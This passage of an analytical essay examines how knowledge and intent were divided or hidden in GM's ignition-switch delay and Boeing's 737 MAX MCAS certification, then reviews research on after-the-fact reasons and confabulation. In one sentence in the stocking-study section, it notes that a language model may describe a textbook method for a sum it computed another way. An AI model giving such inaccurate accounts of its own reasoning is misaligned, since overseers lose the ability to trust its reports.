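In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a switch with a longer plunger, which made the key much harder to turn by accident. Against normal GM practice, he ordered that the new switch keep the old part number. The two switches looked the same from the outside. Investigators later couldn't understand why airbags failed in older Cobalts but not in newer ones, since the parts records showed no change.

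Valukas concluded that DeGiorgio had concealed the change, but it was not a complete secret. A March 2007 note in the file of another engineering inquiry recorded that he had increased the torque. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that, according to a footnote in Valukas's report, a handful of other engineers had received copies of the paperwork. The unchanged part number still misled anyone who relied on the parts records, and DeGiorgio's reason for keeping it remains unclear.

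People outside GM were the first to connect the switch with the airbags in writing. In October 2006 two teenagers died in Wisconsin in a Cobalt whose airbags hadn't deployed. A police officer who examined the car reported in February 2007 that the switch seemed to have been in the Accessory position, which had prevented the airbags from working. In April researchers at Indiana University gave the same explanation and cited GM's bulletin about the switch.

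GM's staff had the police report that year, because they sent it to NHTSA. The regulator didn't use it either. In September 2014, House Energy and Commerce Committee staff found that NHTSA had missed several opportunities to identify the defect from information it held (*Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2014). Divided knowledge is a weak excuse in the case of the Wisconsin crash, because the researchers had put the essential facts in a single document.

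### From a salvage yard to the recall

In 2007 a GM engineer began tracking Cobalt crashes in which the airbags had failed. Two years later, the airbag module's supplier said at a GM meeting that one car's power had registered as Off during a fatal crash, and that this was one of two possible explanations for the airbag failure. The tracking engineer, a company lawyer and a member of Product Investigations attended the meeting, but they still didn't know why the power had been off.

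GM's lawyers became worried about the pattern and arranged a meeting with Product Investigations in July 2011. An investigator took on the case but made little progress for more than six months. In spring 2012, a group of engineers visited a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault, and one of them noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned. They sent a colleague to a bait and tackle shop for scales used to weigh fish, and measured the force needed to turn the key. One of the engineers found the old complaints and the 2005 bulletin, and the next day he told his boss that the switch was the probable cause. The boss told the senior manager in Product Investigations and a company safety lawyer the same day. More precise measurements in May confirmed that most of the cars from model years 2003 to 2007 fell below the specification.

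GM didn't start a recall. The investigator still wanted to know why the newer cars were different and had asked DeGiorgio about changes to the switch. DeGiorgio denied that there had been any relevant ones.

The answer came from a lawsuit over the death of a woman in Georgia. An expert working for her family took two switches apart and compared them, which GM's investigators hadn't done. On 29 April 2013 the family's lawyer showed DeGiorgio X-rays of a short plunger and a long one. DeGiorgio again denied knowing of a change. The next day he took apart two switches himself and saw the difference. He later said he remembered telling his boss and another supervisor, who advised him to let the legal department handle it.

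GM hired an outside expert, who had confirmed the difference by July. It settled the lawsuit for $5 million. The matter entered the formal recall process on 5 November, and GM took 87 days from then to reach a decision. On 7 November it had told NHTSA that this step took an average of 13 days in 2012.

### What Valukas could and couldn't establish

Valukas delivered his 325-page report in May 2014, after investigating for about three months. He told the Senate that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents (Valukas, 2014, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*). The team had also copied executives' hard drives and checked what employees said against the documents and other witnesses' accounts. He described "a lack of accountability, a lack of urgency" and said that the people responsible for safety had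 failed to understand how GM's cars worked.

Barra and GM's board commissioned the investigation, and Valukas was chairman of Jenner & Block, which already worked for GM as outside counsel. The company initially named its own general counsel as co-leader, according to Gardner Business Media's *GM Names Justice Dept. Investigator to Aid Recall Probe*. In 2015 Valukas was one of GM's attorneys in the agreement with prosecutors. These ties are a good reason to be careful with the findings that protected GM's leaders, such as the conclusion that Barra hadn't known about the defective switch until December 2013, though they don't show that any particular finding was wrong.

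Valukas told Congress that he had seen only some records from Delphi, a major GM parts supplier, and had not been able to question its employees (WBOI, 2014). He left it to government officials and the courts to judge whether witnesses were credible and whether anyone had broken the law.

Two phrases from his interviews became famous. According to Time, Barra described the "GM nod," in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and then leaves with no intention of carrying it out. In the "GM salute," people crossed their arms and pointed outward at others to show that the responsibility wasn't theirs. The passage quoted in GM Authority (2014) attributes the description of the salute to a single witness. Both phrases are testimony about habits, given after the scandal had broken, and one came from Barra, who had helped commission the investigation. They fit the long delays, but they can't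 show what happened at a particular meeting in 2005.

Some employees also believed that GM's lawyers wanted no notes taken at safety meetings. This makes the "impenetrable" finding harder to interpret, because when committee members avoid taking notes, the files can have the same gap whether or not anyone made the decision.

### How much one engineer explains

Valukas blamed dozens of employees, but he traced the origin of the problem, and much of the delay, to "a single engineer," according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for 'switch from hell' falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014). That engineer, DeGiorgio, approved the bad switch, replaced it without changing the part number and denied the change when investigators asked. Fortune (2014) reported that Valukas's team found nobody else who had known that the original switch was below specification when DeGiorgio approved it. These cars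 wouldn't have had the defect if he had insisted on the required torque, and investigators would probably have found the cause sooner if he had changed the part number.

But his actions can't explain the decisions of 2005, because the engineers who closed the inquiries knew that the key slipped and had heard a colleague call it a safety problem. His denials also can't explain all of the delay after May 2012, when investigators knew that most of the older cars were below specification, even if they didn't know why the newer ones were different. At the House hearing in June 2014, Representative Diana DeGette complained that Valukas had not fully explained the approval, the redesign or the reason GM didn't treat stalling as a safety issue (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016).

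### The records the report left out

Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, challenged the claim that GM's engineers had honestly misunderstood stalling. In a letter to Valukas, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) pointed to a recall missing from the report. In May 2004, six months before the first Cobalt inquiry, a GM committee had recalled some Oldsmobile and GMC vehicles because an electrical fault could make them stall. GM called this a safety defect in its recall notice. The group also criticized Valukas for not examining the 2,039 death and injury reports that GM had filed with NHTSA on the cars with the bad switch.

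The old classification of the ignition switch problem became much harder to defend in March 2010, when GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was, by itself, a safety defect. The company had known for years that the ignition switch could cut power steering in the same model, along with the engine and the power assistance for the brakes. Before that recall, engineers who knew about both problems could more easily have argued that the 2004 case was different, because those vehicles might not restart and GM recalled them only after a long investigation by NHTSA.

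Ditlow concluded that Valukas had designed the report to avoid criminal prosecution. The omissions are real, but they don't show what Valukas intended. In any case, prosecutors charged GM the following year.

### What GM admitted in 2015

The prosecutors charged GM with scheming to conceal a safety defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they promised to seek dismissal of the charges after three years if GM met its terms, which included forfeiting $900 million. GM admitted that some of its staff had known from about spring 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags. They had deliberately kept the matter "offline," outside the normal recall process. They wanted an affordable repair, enough parts, and answers to any questions from NHTSA and the public before they announced anything. In the meantime, they gave NHTSA presentations about how promptly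 GM handled safety problems, and dealers sold about 800 used cars with the defective switch and a GM safety certification.

GM's procedures made this kind of delay easier. Only a committee of three vice presidents could decide on a recall, and no employee had authority to report a defect to NHTSA until that committee had found one. As long as the case stayed offline, individual employees could know about a deadly defect without GM having formally found one. This division of responsibility had already helped to hide the problem from GM's engineers, and it now helped some of its staff keep the defect from the regulator.

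The agreement is strong evidence of what GM's staff knew and when, because the company accepted the facts and promised not to contradict them. It is weaker evidence of any individual's intentions, because GM negotiated it and prosecutors relied partly on facts from the company's own investigation. The agreement identifies employees only by job title, and they had no chance to answer it in court. Prosecutors announced no charges against individuals.

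From spring 2012 onward, hidden purpose explains much of the delay. From 2004 to 2011, divided knowledge explains why the engineers missed the switch's effect on the airbags, but this explanation weakens as reports accumulate in GM's own files. There is little sign of a moving standard, because the torque specification never changed and the engineers didn't justify each decision by a slightly looser one before it. The decisions of 2005 might have been a group-level result, but an investigator would need to know what each committee member thought, and the public record contains only one clear dissent.

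## The Boeing 737 MAX and the public inquiries

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered a flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

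General Motors chose the lawyer who investigated its ignition switch, but Boeing could not choose its investigators. Several public bodies examined the MAX and how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the U.S. regulator, had certified it. Much of what is known about Boeing's internal discussions comes from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so its judgments need more caution than the emails and minutes it quotes.

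In those emails and minutes, Boeing engineers asked about the weaknesses that later contributed to the crashes. The documents also record a reason for downplaying MCAS.

### What MCAS did

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and believed it didn't have time to design a new plane. It decided to put larger engines on the 737, which regulators had first certified in 1967. The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing mounted the engines farther forward and higher up. This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle becomes too steep, the wing loses lift and the plane stalls.

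In a high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a certification test, pilots felt the control column's resistance decrease as they pulled back. FAA rules require the force to change smoothly. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found that they didn't solve the problem, and turned to software called MCAS. It lowered the nose without any command from the pilot by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail.

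Each MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on either side, but MCAS read only one per flight, alternating between them. Boeing had earlier built a version with more safeguards for an Air Force refueling tanker. According to the House Transportation Committee, the tanker's MCAS used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick. On the MAX, pilots had to use two switches to cut electrical power to the stabilizer to stop MCAS.

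A Lion Air crew did that the day before the first crash. A mechanic had just fitted a refurbished sensor, and its false readings set off MCAS. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the other two what to do. They landed safely. In the maintenance log, the captain listed the warnings he had seen but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew took over the same plane without knowing how the previous crew had handled the problem. MCAS activated more than 20 times on their flight.

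### The redesign and the documents that didn't change

Boeing originally limited MCAS to high speeds and to conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and the system could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It kept the single sensor, so a false reading could now make MCAS push the nose down much harder, and at speeds where the earlier version would have stayed inactive.

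When House staff asked whose job it was to tell the FAA about such a change, Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, answered that the certification plans "would have to be updated." These plans set out how Boeing would show that each system met the rules.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel with members from the FAA, NASA and aviation authorities, looked into this for the FAA and published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). In a passage that the House Transportation Committee quotes, the panel found that nobody had updated the certification plans to describe the low-speed extension. Some documents submitted under those plans, including the preliminary safety assessment, were also out of date. The Transportation Department's inspector general likewise found that Boeing hadn't submitted certification documents on the changes,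 including the large increase in MCAS's power to lower the nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff drafted a review that the agency never finalized. They noted missing information but found no "noncompliances." They also concluded that an independent reviewer couldn't have understood the full system, or its links to other systems, from Boeing's safety assessment. If both findings are right, Boeing could follow the rules and still leave its regulator without a usable description of MCAS.

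The inspector general found that FAA employees involved in flight tests knew about the redesign, while certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they didn't, as Courthouse News reported. This fits Boeing's slides from March 2016, which included a plan for FAA pilots to try the new version in a simulator in June and in the air in July. That plan makes it unlikely that Boeing was trying to hide the redesign from the whole agency.

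### How the FAA delegated certification

Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's employees determine compliance on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees are called authorized representatives, and they are supposed to put the interests of the FAA and the flying public before the company's.

For each part of the plane, Boeing submitted a certification plan and proposed which findings its own representatives should make. The FAA decided which findings to delegate and could delegate more as the work went on. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans for the MAX. This count is limited evidence because one plan may matter far more to safety than another. The handling of the documents about MCAS is better evidence.

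Most of the material on MCAS fell under two plans. Boeing proposed in the stabilizer plan that its representatives make all the findings. In April 2015 the FAA agreed to delegate several items but kept the safety analysis that covered MCAS. Boeing submitted a revised analysis in November 2016. In December the FAA accepted the submission and delegated approval of the analysis to Boeing.

The other plan dealt with the automatic flight controls. Here too the FAA at first kept the authority to approve the safety analysis. In January 2017 it rejected a version that needed corrections, and at the same time it authorized Boeing's representatives to approve the corrected one. The FAA certified the plane on 8 March. It had considered both analyses important enough to keep, but gave up the final say on each in the last few months of the certification process.

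The international panel thought that FAA staff would have struggled to assess MCAS even with the documents in front of them, because the documents lacked key details such as which signals the system used and how far it could move the stabilizer. It wrote that information about MCAS was "fragmented" and went to "disconnected groups." FAA records list 88 issue papers on the MAX, each about a particular certification question, but none specifically addressed MCAS. The panel believed that a fully informed staff would probably have required one, and that it would probably have identified the danger that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the control column.

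AVweb's *Review Panel* reported that nobody evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function during certification. The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design (Insurance Journal), and it cited "undue pressures" on Boeing's authorized staff (AIN (2019)). The inspector general's report was milder about this pressure, describing all "formally reported" cases as "satisfactorily addressed" (ARY News, *Boeing kept authorities in the dark on key 737 MAX design changes*). But employees under pressure may not report it formally. In November 2018, the FAA also opened a compliance action against Boeing over undue pressure and then rejected the company's response.

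A dispute over the MAX's rudder cable suggests what might have happened if FAA specialists had understood MCAS. At least six of them would not agree to a proposal that would let Boeing certify the plane without redesigning the cable, which fragments from an exploding engine could damage. The FAA convened a review board and an expert panel. The panel found in January 2017 that the proposal didn't meet the minimum level of safety, and the board agreed, but managers overruled both. The House Transportation Committee counted at least 18 FAA officials who had opposed the decision.

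So specialists who knew enough about MCAS might not have stopped it either. But they would have left a written objection, and an investigator could have identified the manager who dismissed it. No such objection exists, because the people responsible for raising one didn't know enough about the system.

### The morning of 30 March 2016

At 8:00 that morning, senior leaders of the MAX program met in Everett, Washington, to hear the engineers' proposal for redesigning MCAS. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the program's general manager, approved it.

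At 11:16, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed an official in the FAA group that evaluated pilot training to ask permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. He assured the official that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope." This described the original version reasonably well, but was much less accurate for the redesign that Teal and Leverkuhn had approved three hours earlier. The official didn't know about the redesign and granted the request.

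The timing looks suspicious, and the committee's staff tried to find out whether the two events were connected. Leverkuhn told them he hadn't known about the request. Teal answered "I don't recall" to four questions about it. Both men believed someone should have told Forkner and his team about the redesign, but neither was certain that anyone had. The staff couldn't interview Forkner or determine what he knew that morning.

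If nobody had told Forkner, this is a clear case of divided knowledge, in which one part of the company expanded a system while another part told the regulator that pilots didn't need to hear about it. If he did know, he misled the official. A distribution list for the engineers' slides or a message to Forkner about the meeting could help settle the question. In January 2017, more than nine months after the redesign, he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another training document, a table of differences between the MAX and the previous 737. He had had more time to learn about the redesign by then, but that doesn't prove he knew.

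Prosecutors later charged Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The acquittal means that prosecutors didn't prove the charges beyond a reasonable doubt, but it doesn't establish who at Boeing told whom about the redesign.

### The slow-reaction test

Boeing had known since 2012 that an MCAS malfunction could be deadly. That autumn, its pilots practiced in a simulator what to do if the stabilizer began to move by itself during a high-speed turn. One pilot, working with a colleague, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the outcome "catastrophic," a term the FAA uses for failures expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the plane.

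On 1 November 2012 an engineer emailed colleagues about these results. He asked whether pilots who had been trained on MCAS, or at least knew about it, would react quickly enough to justify rating the failure "hazardous," or whether Boeing should raise the rating to catastrophic. Boeing kept the lower rating, which in its assessment did not require a backup such as a second sensor.

The slow reaction then appeared in six internal coordination sheets between July 2015 and June 2018, in nearly the same wording each time. According to the sheets, a typical pilot would react in about four seconds, and with training and teamwork the failure was hazardous, but a reaction of more than ten seconds would be catastrophic because the crew couldn't stop the plane from gaining too much speed. One sheet is dated 30 March 2016, the day of the redesign, and gives the new limit of 2.5 degrees.

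At least four authorized representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received these sheets. The House Transportation Committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA about the result. Boeing found no record of sharing the sheets with the agency either, and no rule specifically required it to. The test showed that a professional test pilot could be slow, though it included too few pilots to show how often real crews would be.

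Boeing's four-second assumption was in line with FAA guidance on how quickly pilots respond to a runaway stabilizer, a failure they already knew how to handle. The international panel found no studies that supported the guidance. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board found that a bad sensor could activate MCAS and set off several warnings at the same time, and that Boeing had never tested how pilots would cope with all of this at once.

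The 2012 email's author was considering pilots who had some training on MCAS or knowledge of it. After March 2016 the manual no longer mentioned MCAS, so airline pilots lacked that knowledge. No single document shows this problem, and it isn't clear that anybody at Boeing compared the two decisions.

### Questions from the engineers

People inside Boeing also knew that MCAS relied on one sensor. In December 2015 an engineer who served as an authorized representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS was undoing his adjustments to the stabilizer, and the same engineer asked for further examination.

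Another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading. A colleague replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately," but it did not do so on the two flights that crashed. Somebody else asked whether the repeated activations were a safety issue and was told they probably weren't, unless a pilot kept fighting MCAS and ended up with the stabilizer badly out of position.

On 22 June a group met to settle these questions. According to the minutes, they discussed a false high reading that would cause MCAS to move the stabilizer. They concluded that other systems would also react, that the effect of MCAS would be small by comparison, and that there was "no need to redesign." Boeing later said the experts and pilots involved had expected crews to manage the problem with familiar techniques. It also told the FAA in December 2018 that its staff had judged repeated activation no worse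 than a single activation. The reasoning was in an email summarizing the June meeting, but Boeing acknowledged that it was not in the formal certification records.

This meeting suggests that divided knowledge does not fully explain the crashes. The people in the room had connected the faulty sensor with the moving stabilizer, but they misjudged the danger. Investigators of the Lion Air crash later found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after only two activations if the pilot did nothing to counter them.

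### What the chief project engineer didn't know

Teal told the committee's staff in May 2020 that when he approved MCAS, he hadn't known that it relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic. He had learned of the slow-reaction test only while preparing for the interview. Leverkuhn said he hadn't known about the test either.

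Teal said his job covered the plane's requirements, design, testing and certification, but the engineers reported to the heads of their own specialties rather than directly to him. "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," he said. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA.

He testified more than a year after the second crash, when it was much safer to have been ignorant of these facts than to have known them and approved the design anyway. The committee's account does not contradict him. But ignorance is a weak defense under Thompson's test for responsibility, which excuses it only if it isn't negligent. Before approving a system that can push the nose down by itself, a chief project engineer could reasonably be expected to ask how many sensors control it.

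### The 2013 meeting

Three years before the redesign, a group of Boeing employees discussed what to call MCAS. According to an entry in Boeing's tracking database dated 21 May 2013, "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost" through changes to manuals and training. The entry recommended looking into dropping the name and describing the function as "revised speed trim." Speed trim was an existing 737 system that also moved the stabilizer.

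According to an email of 7 June summarizing the outcome, "there may be greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasized that MCAS was new. The group therefore planned to use the name MCAS internally and describe the system to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

Boeing had a strong commercial interest in limiting training. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after a course with no simulator time. Earlier in May, Teal had emailed senior managers a list of open risks to the program. One was that pilots might need more training than this, and he mentioned an autopilot change that resulted from adding MCAS as a possible cause.

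The inspector general's findings suggest that the FAA didn't make MCAS an area of emphasis because Boeing's early briefings presented it as a modification of speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions. Indonesian investigators pointed out that MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than speed trim did. A crew that didn't know about MCAS might have mistaken its movements for ordinary speed trim.

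But the 2013 group was discussing the weaker, high-speed version of MCAS, so its members couldn't have meant to conceal the 2.5-degree version, which didn't exist yet. Boeing kept their description after the redesign, and in January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash, it was still telling the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of pilot training remained valid.

### Boeing's reply and the other inquiries

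Boeing rejected the charge that it had hidden MCAS. In a letter to the committee in September 2020, its lawyer wrote that over many years employees had disclosed the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had called it "new." About the 2013 meeting, he wrote that the team had recommended keeping the name MCAS and that its manager had agreed.

Some evidence supports this reply. The committee's staff conceded that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system and that Boeing had told the FAA about it, sometimes describing it as new. In July 2014 Forkner and a colleague showed Southwest Airlines two slides explaining what MCAS did. No senior Boeing officials attended the 2013 meeting. The staff also wrote that it was difficult to know whether Boeing's handling of the manuals and test data was deliberately deceptive or simply poor judgment.

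But the letter doesn't address the other half of the plan, which was how to describe MCAS outside the company. It also doesn't resolve the conflict between the minutes and what Boeing's chief executive told Congress in 2019, that the manuals left out MCAS to avoid burdening pilots with unnecessary detail.

A special committee appointed by the Department of Transportation put more weight on the certification process. It reported in January 2020, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). The committee found that communications had in some cases been fragmented, and that no overall assessment of the plane's operational risk "was required, or presented." If the rules did not require anyone to assess the operational risk of the whole plane, everyone could complete their own task and the assessment could still be left undone. Analysts use methods such as AcciMap and STAMP to look for gaps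 of this kind between organizations.

The two leading Republicans on the House committee and its aviation panel took a similar view of the inspector general's report, saying in a statement published by AJOT that the FAA had followed the certification process of the time and that some of the assumptions behind its decisions now needed another look. The inspector general's timeline contained no recommendations (DOT OIG, 2020). The majority staff saw the same compliance as evidence that the regulatory system was broken, but the two readings are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests.

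The Senate Commerce Committee's investigators were harsher about what happened after the crashes. They concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure, and that senior FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review. If those leaders did obstruct it, the inspector general may have worked from an incomplete account, and any lack of evidence in that report would be weaker grounds for a conclusion. Misconduct during the recertification still wouldn't show what anyone intended in 2016.

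### A recorded purpose and a divided design

Boeing chose its description of MCAS to avoid extra scrutiny. Employees wrote this purpose down and an authorized representative accepted it, but the company didn't tell the FAA. This part of the case is therefore an example of hidden purpose, although the evidence was in Boeing's own database all along.

The purpose doesn't explain the design, since nobody in the 2013 minutes proposed using one sensor or letting MCAS activate repeatedly. The FAA (2021) listed those as its first two safety issues with the plane. Boeing's engineers had discussed both and wrongly concluded that pilots could cope. Teal says he approved the system without knowing about either, and the FAA's certification engineers say they didn't know about the redesign. Divided knowledge explains why these people didn't step in, but not why the group that met in June 2016 judged wrongly.

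A standard that shifts over time explains this case less well than it explained NASA's. In a single redesign, Boeing more than tripled the limit on how far the system could move the stabilizer, yet the coordination sheets from before and after the change contained nearly the same assessment of the danger if a pilot responded slowly.

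## Official reasons written after the decision

Investigators could compare Boeing's public reason for leaving MCAS out of the manuals with minutes its employees had written years earlier. Often, though, the only recorded reason was written after the decision. Its author may believe it completely even if it had nothing to do with the choice. Sociologists have described this in clinics, juries and offices, and psychologists have produced something like it in experiments with shoppers and students.

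### Clinic files and jury rooms

In the 1960s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied how an outpatient psychiatric clinic in Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat, expecting to find the answer in the clinic's files. After a first trial, he had to use research assistants with sociology degrees and let them draw inferences from the files, but most of his questions still went unanswered (Garfinkel, 2000, *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*, a German translation of a chapter first published in 1967).

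Garfinkel thought the clinic had good reasons for keeping such poor records. Staff wrote notes for colleagues who already knew how the clinic worked. They also wrote them so they could show later, if asked, that they had dealt with a patient properly. Recording why they chose one applicant over another served neither purpose.

An organization's rules about what people must write down affect how much an investigator can conclude from a gap in its files. NASA required a signed justification for every waiver, so its archive is full of reasons. Nobody in Victoria had to justify the choice of private guards on the afternoon they made it, and Coate found no written reason. The difference reflects these rules at least as much as how carefully people thought.

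Garfinkel also worked on a study of juries that used recordings of deliberations and interviews with jurors. Jurors are supposed to establish the facts, apply the law and then reach a verdict. He argued that they often settled on the outcome first and then worked out what made it correct. In interviews, they described a process much closer to the official one than to what they had done.

In a later experiment testing a milder version of this idea, Carlson and Russo gave 248 college students written evidence from a mock civil or criminal trial. The students first watched a court video warning them against hasty conclusions. As they read, they noted which side each piece of evidence supported and which verdict they favored so far. According to Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions*, 75 percent of them showed some distortion, reading the evidence as more favorable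 to the side they were already leaning toward. The students wrote down their reasons before reaching a verdict, so a document written before a decision may still give reasons that came after the preference.

### Analysis as a sign of good management

Meyer and Rowan proposed in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt many of their departments, procedures and analyses because outsiders expect a well-run organization to have them. One of their examples is the economic forecast. It can reassure investors even though "no one may read, understand, or believe" it, and if a plan fails, managers can point to the forecast as proof that they acted prudently. The paper is theoretical and draws on other people's research, so it explains why such forecasts might exist but doesn't show how often managers ignore them.

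Martha Feldman and James March (1981) asked why organizations gather so much information that they don't use. In a passage quoted by the management blog Eight to Late (*The unspoken life of information in organisations*, 2012), they wrote that people in organizations "act first and receive requested information later." They argued that this is partly because collecting information shows others that a manager is competent. Managers also know that people will judge their decisions after the results are in, so they have an incentive to collect more information than they need. Feldman and March were interpreting earlier studies of organizations, and they too gave no estimate of how common the pattern is.

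Managers can write official reasons after a decision without lying. *Is Decision-Based Evidence Making Necessarily Bad?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes research in firms that distinguished between evidence managers use to make a decision, to inform one, and to support one. The research also found that subordinates shape evidence to fit what they think their leaders expect. A leader could therefore cite a favorable analysis in good faith, unaware that the analyst had guessed the desired answer. Abrahamson and Beaumard (2008), in *What Lies Behind Organizational Facades and How Organizational Facades Lie*, describe the result as a front that reassures the people whose money and support the organization needs.

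### The stocking study

These accounts don't establish whether people know their own reasons and write down different ones. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, collected evidence that people often don't know their own reasons.

In their best-known study, 52 passersby in a store examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but when the interviewer asked why, nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no. The researchers found this effect by accident while trying unsuccessfully to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments.

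Another of their experiments is closer to the problem an investigator faces. They had 81 students memorize word pairs, including "ocean-moon," and later gave them tasks such as naming a detergent. Across eight such tasks, learning the related pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10 to 20 percent. Students who named Tide explained that it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Those statements may well have been true. For about half of these students, the stated reason may even have been the cause, since they would probably have given the expected answer without the word pair. The experiment shows that the words influenced the group, but not which students they influenced.

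In a third experiment, students read an upsetting passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no measurable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86 percent of those who read it said it had added to that impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect. Both groups seem to have based their answers on a general idea of what affects readers, much as a language model may describe the method taught in school for a sum it worked out another way. An official asked about an old decision could also give the reason any sensible outsider would suggest.

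Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect.

### What the critics found

Early critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly couldn't report. They also reanalyzed a related experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows and found clear evidence that its participants had some access to the causes of their judgments.

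Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) questioned the stocking study itself, pointing out that shoppers probably examined the pairs one after another, from left to right, and that position may have mattered only through this order. A shopper could then correctly report how she compared the last two pairs and still sincerely deny that position had influenced her. The philosophy article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that looking inward can at best reveal the process of deciding, and that researchers have wrongly expected it to reveal what caused that process.

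The preference for the right-hand side hasn't held up as a general rule either. When Paul Rodway and colleagues (2012) asked people to choose among identical pairs of socks in a line, the participants favored the middle pair. Position still affected their choices, but differently than in the original study. People are also better at explaining more ordinary choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between options with several features and then say how much each feature had counted. Their answers were fairly accurate.

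A shopper choosing between identical stockings has no real difference to judge by, so almost any small influence can decide the choice. Some organizational decisions resemble this more than others. Nobody in Victoria seems to have compared guards with police, so an official pressed for a reason would have had little to remember. DeGiorgio, at General Motors, had test results and a warning from the supplier when he approved the ignition switch, so he was much better placed to know why he approved it.

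### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Each person made 15 choices, and on three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why the person had chosen it.

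Participants noticed no more than 26 percent of the switches. When they missed one, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down a few seconds earlier. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had, so those details could not have caused the original choice. The researchers called this choice blindness, and they found these explanations hard to tell apart from explanations of genuine choices.

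Later experiments have found the effect with more important decisions. Owen McLaughlin and Jason Somerville (2013) tested it with a choice of pension and reported that people detected no more than 37 percent of the switches. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces but added a careful interview, before the switch, that helped participants recall how they had made their choice. These participants detected about 80 percent of the switches, which suggests that people can know more about their decisions than they usually report if someone asks soon and in the right way.

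Inquiries usually question witnesses months or years after a decision, when the witnesses have read the news coverage and talked to lawyers, so a fluent explanation isn't much better evidence than a vague one. Daniel Andrews, the premier of Victoria, could not say why he had mentioned private security to reporters. This frustrated the inquiry, but a confident answer might have been less accurate. Investigators still have to check a failure to remember against the records, such as Teal's repeated "I don't recall" about the morning of Boeing's redesign, because it can also protect the witness.

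### What investigators know that participants didn't

An investigator knows how things turned out, which nobody knew at the time of the decision. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) tested how knowing the outcome changes people's judgment. He gave students a short description of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He told some students nothing about the result and told others that a particular outcome had occurred. All of them estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the description.

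Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a 34 percent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57 percent. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and they still couldn't set it aside. This tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was is called hindsight bias. Chen and colleagues (2021) replicated the second experiment's finding with 890 people.

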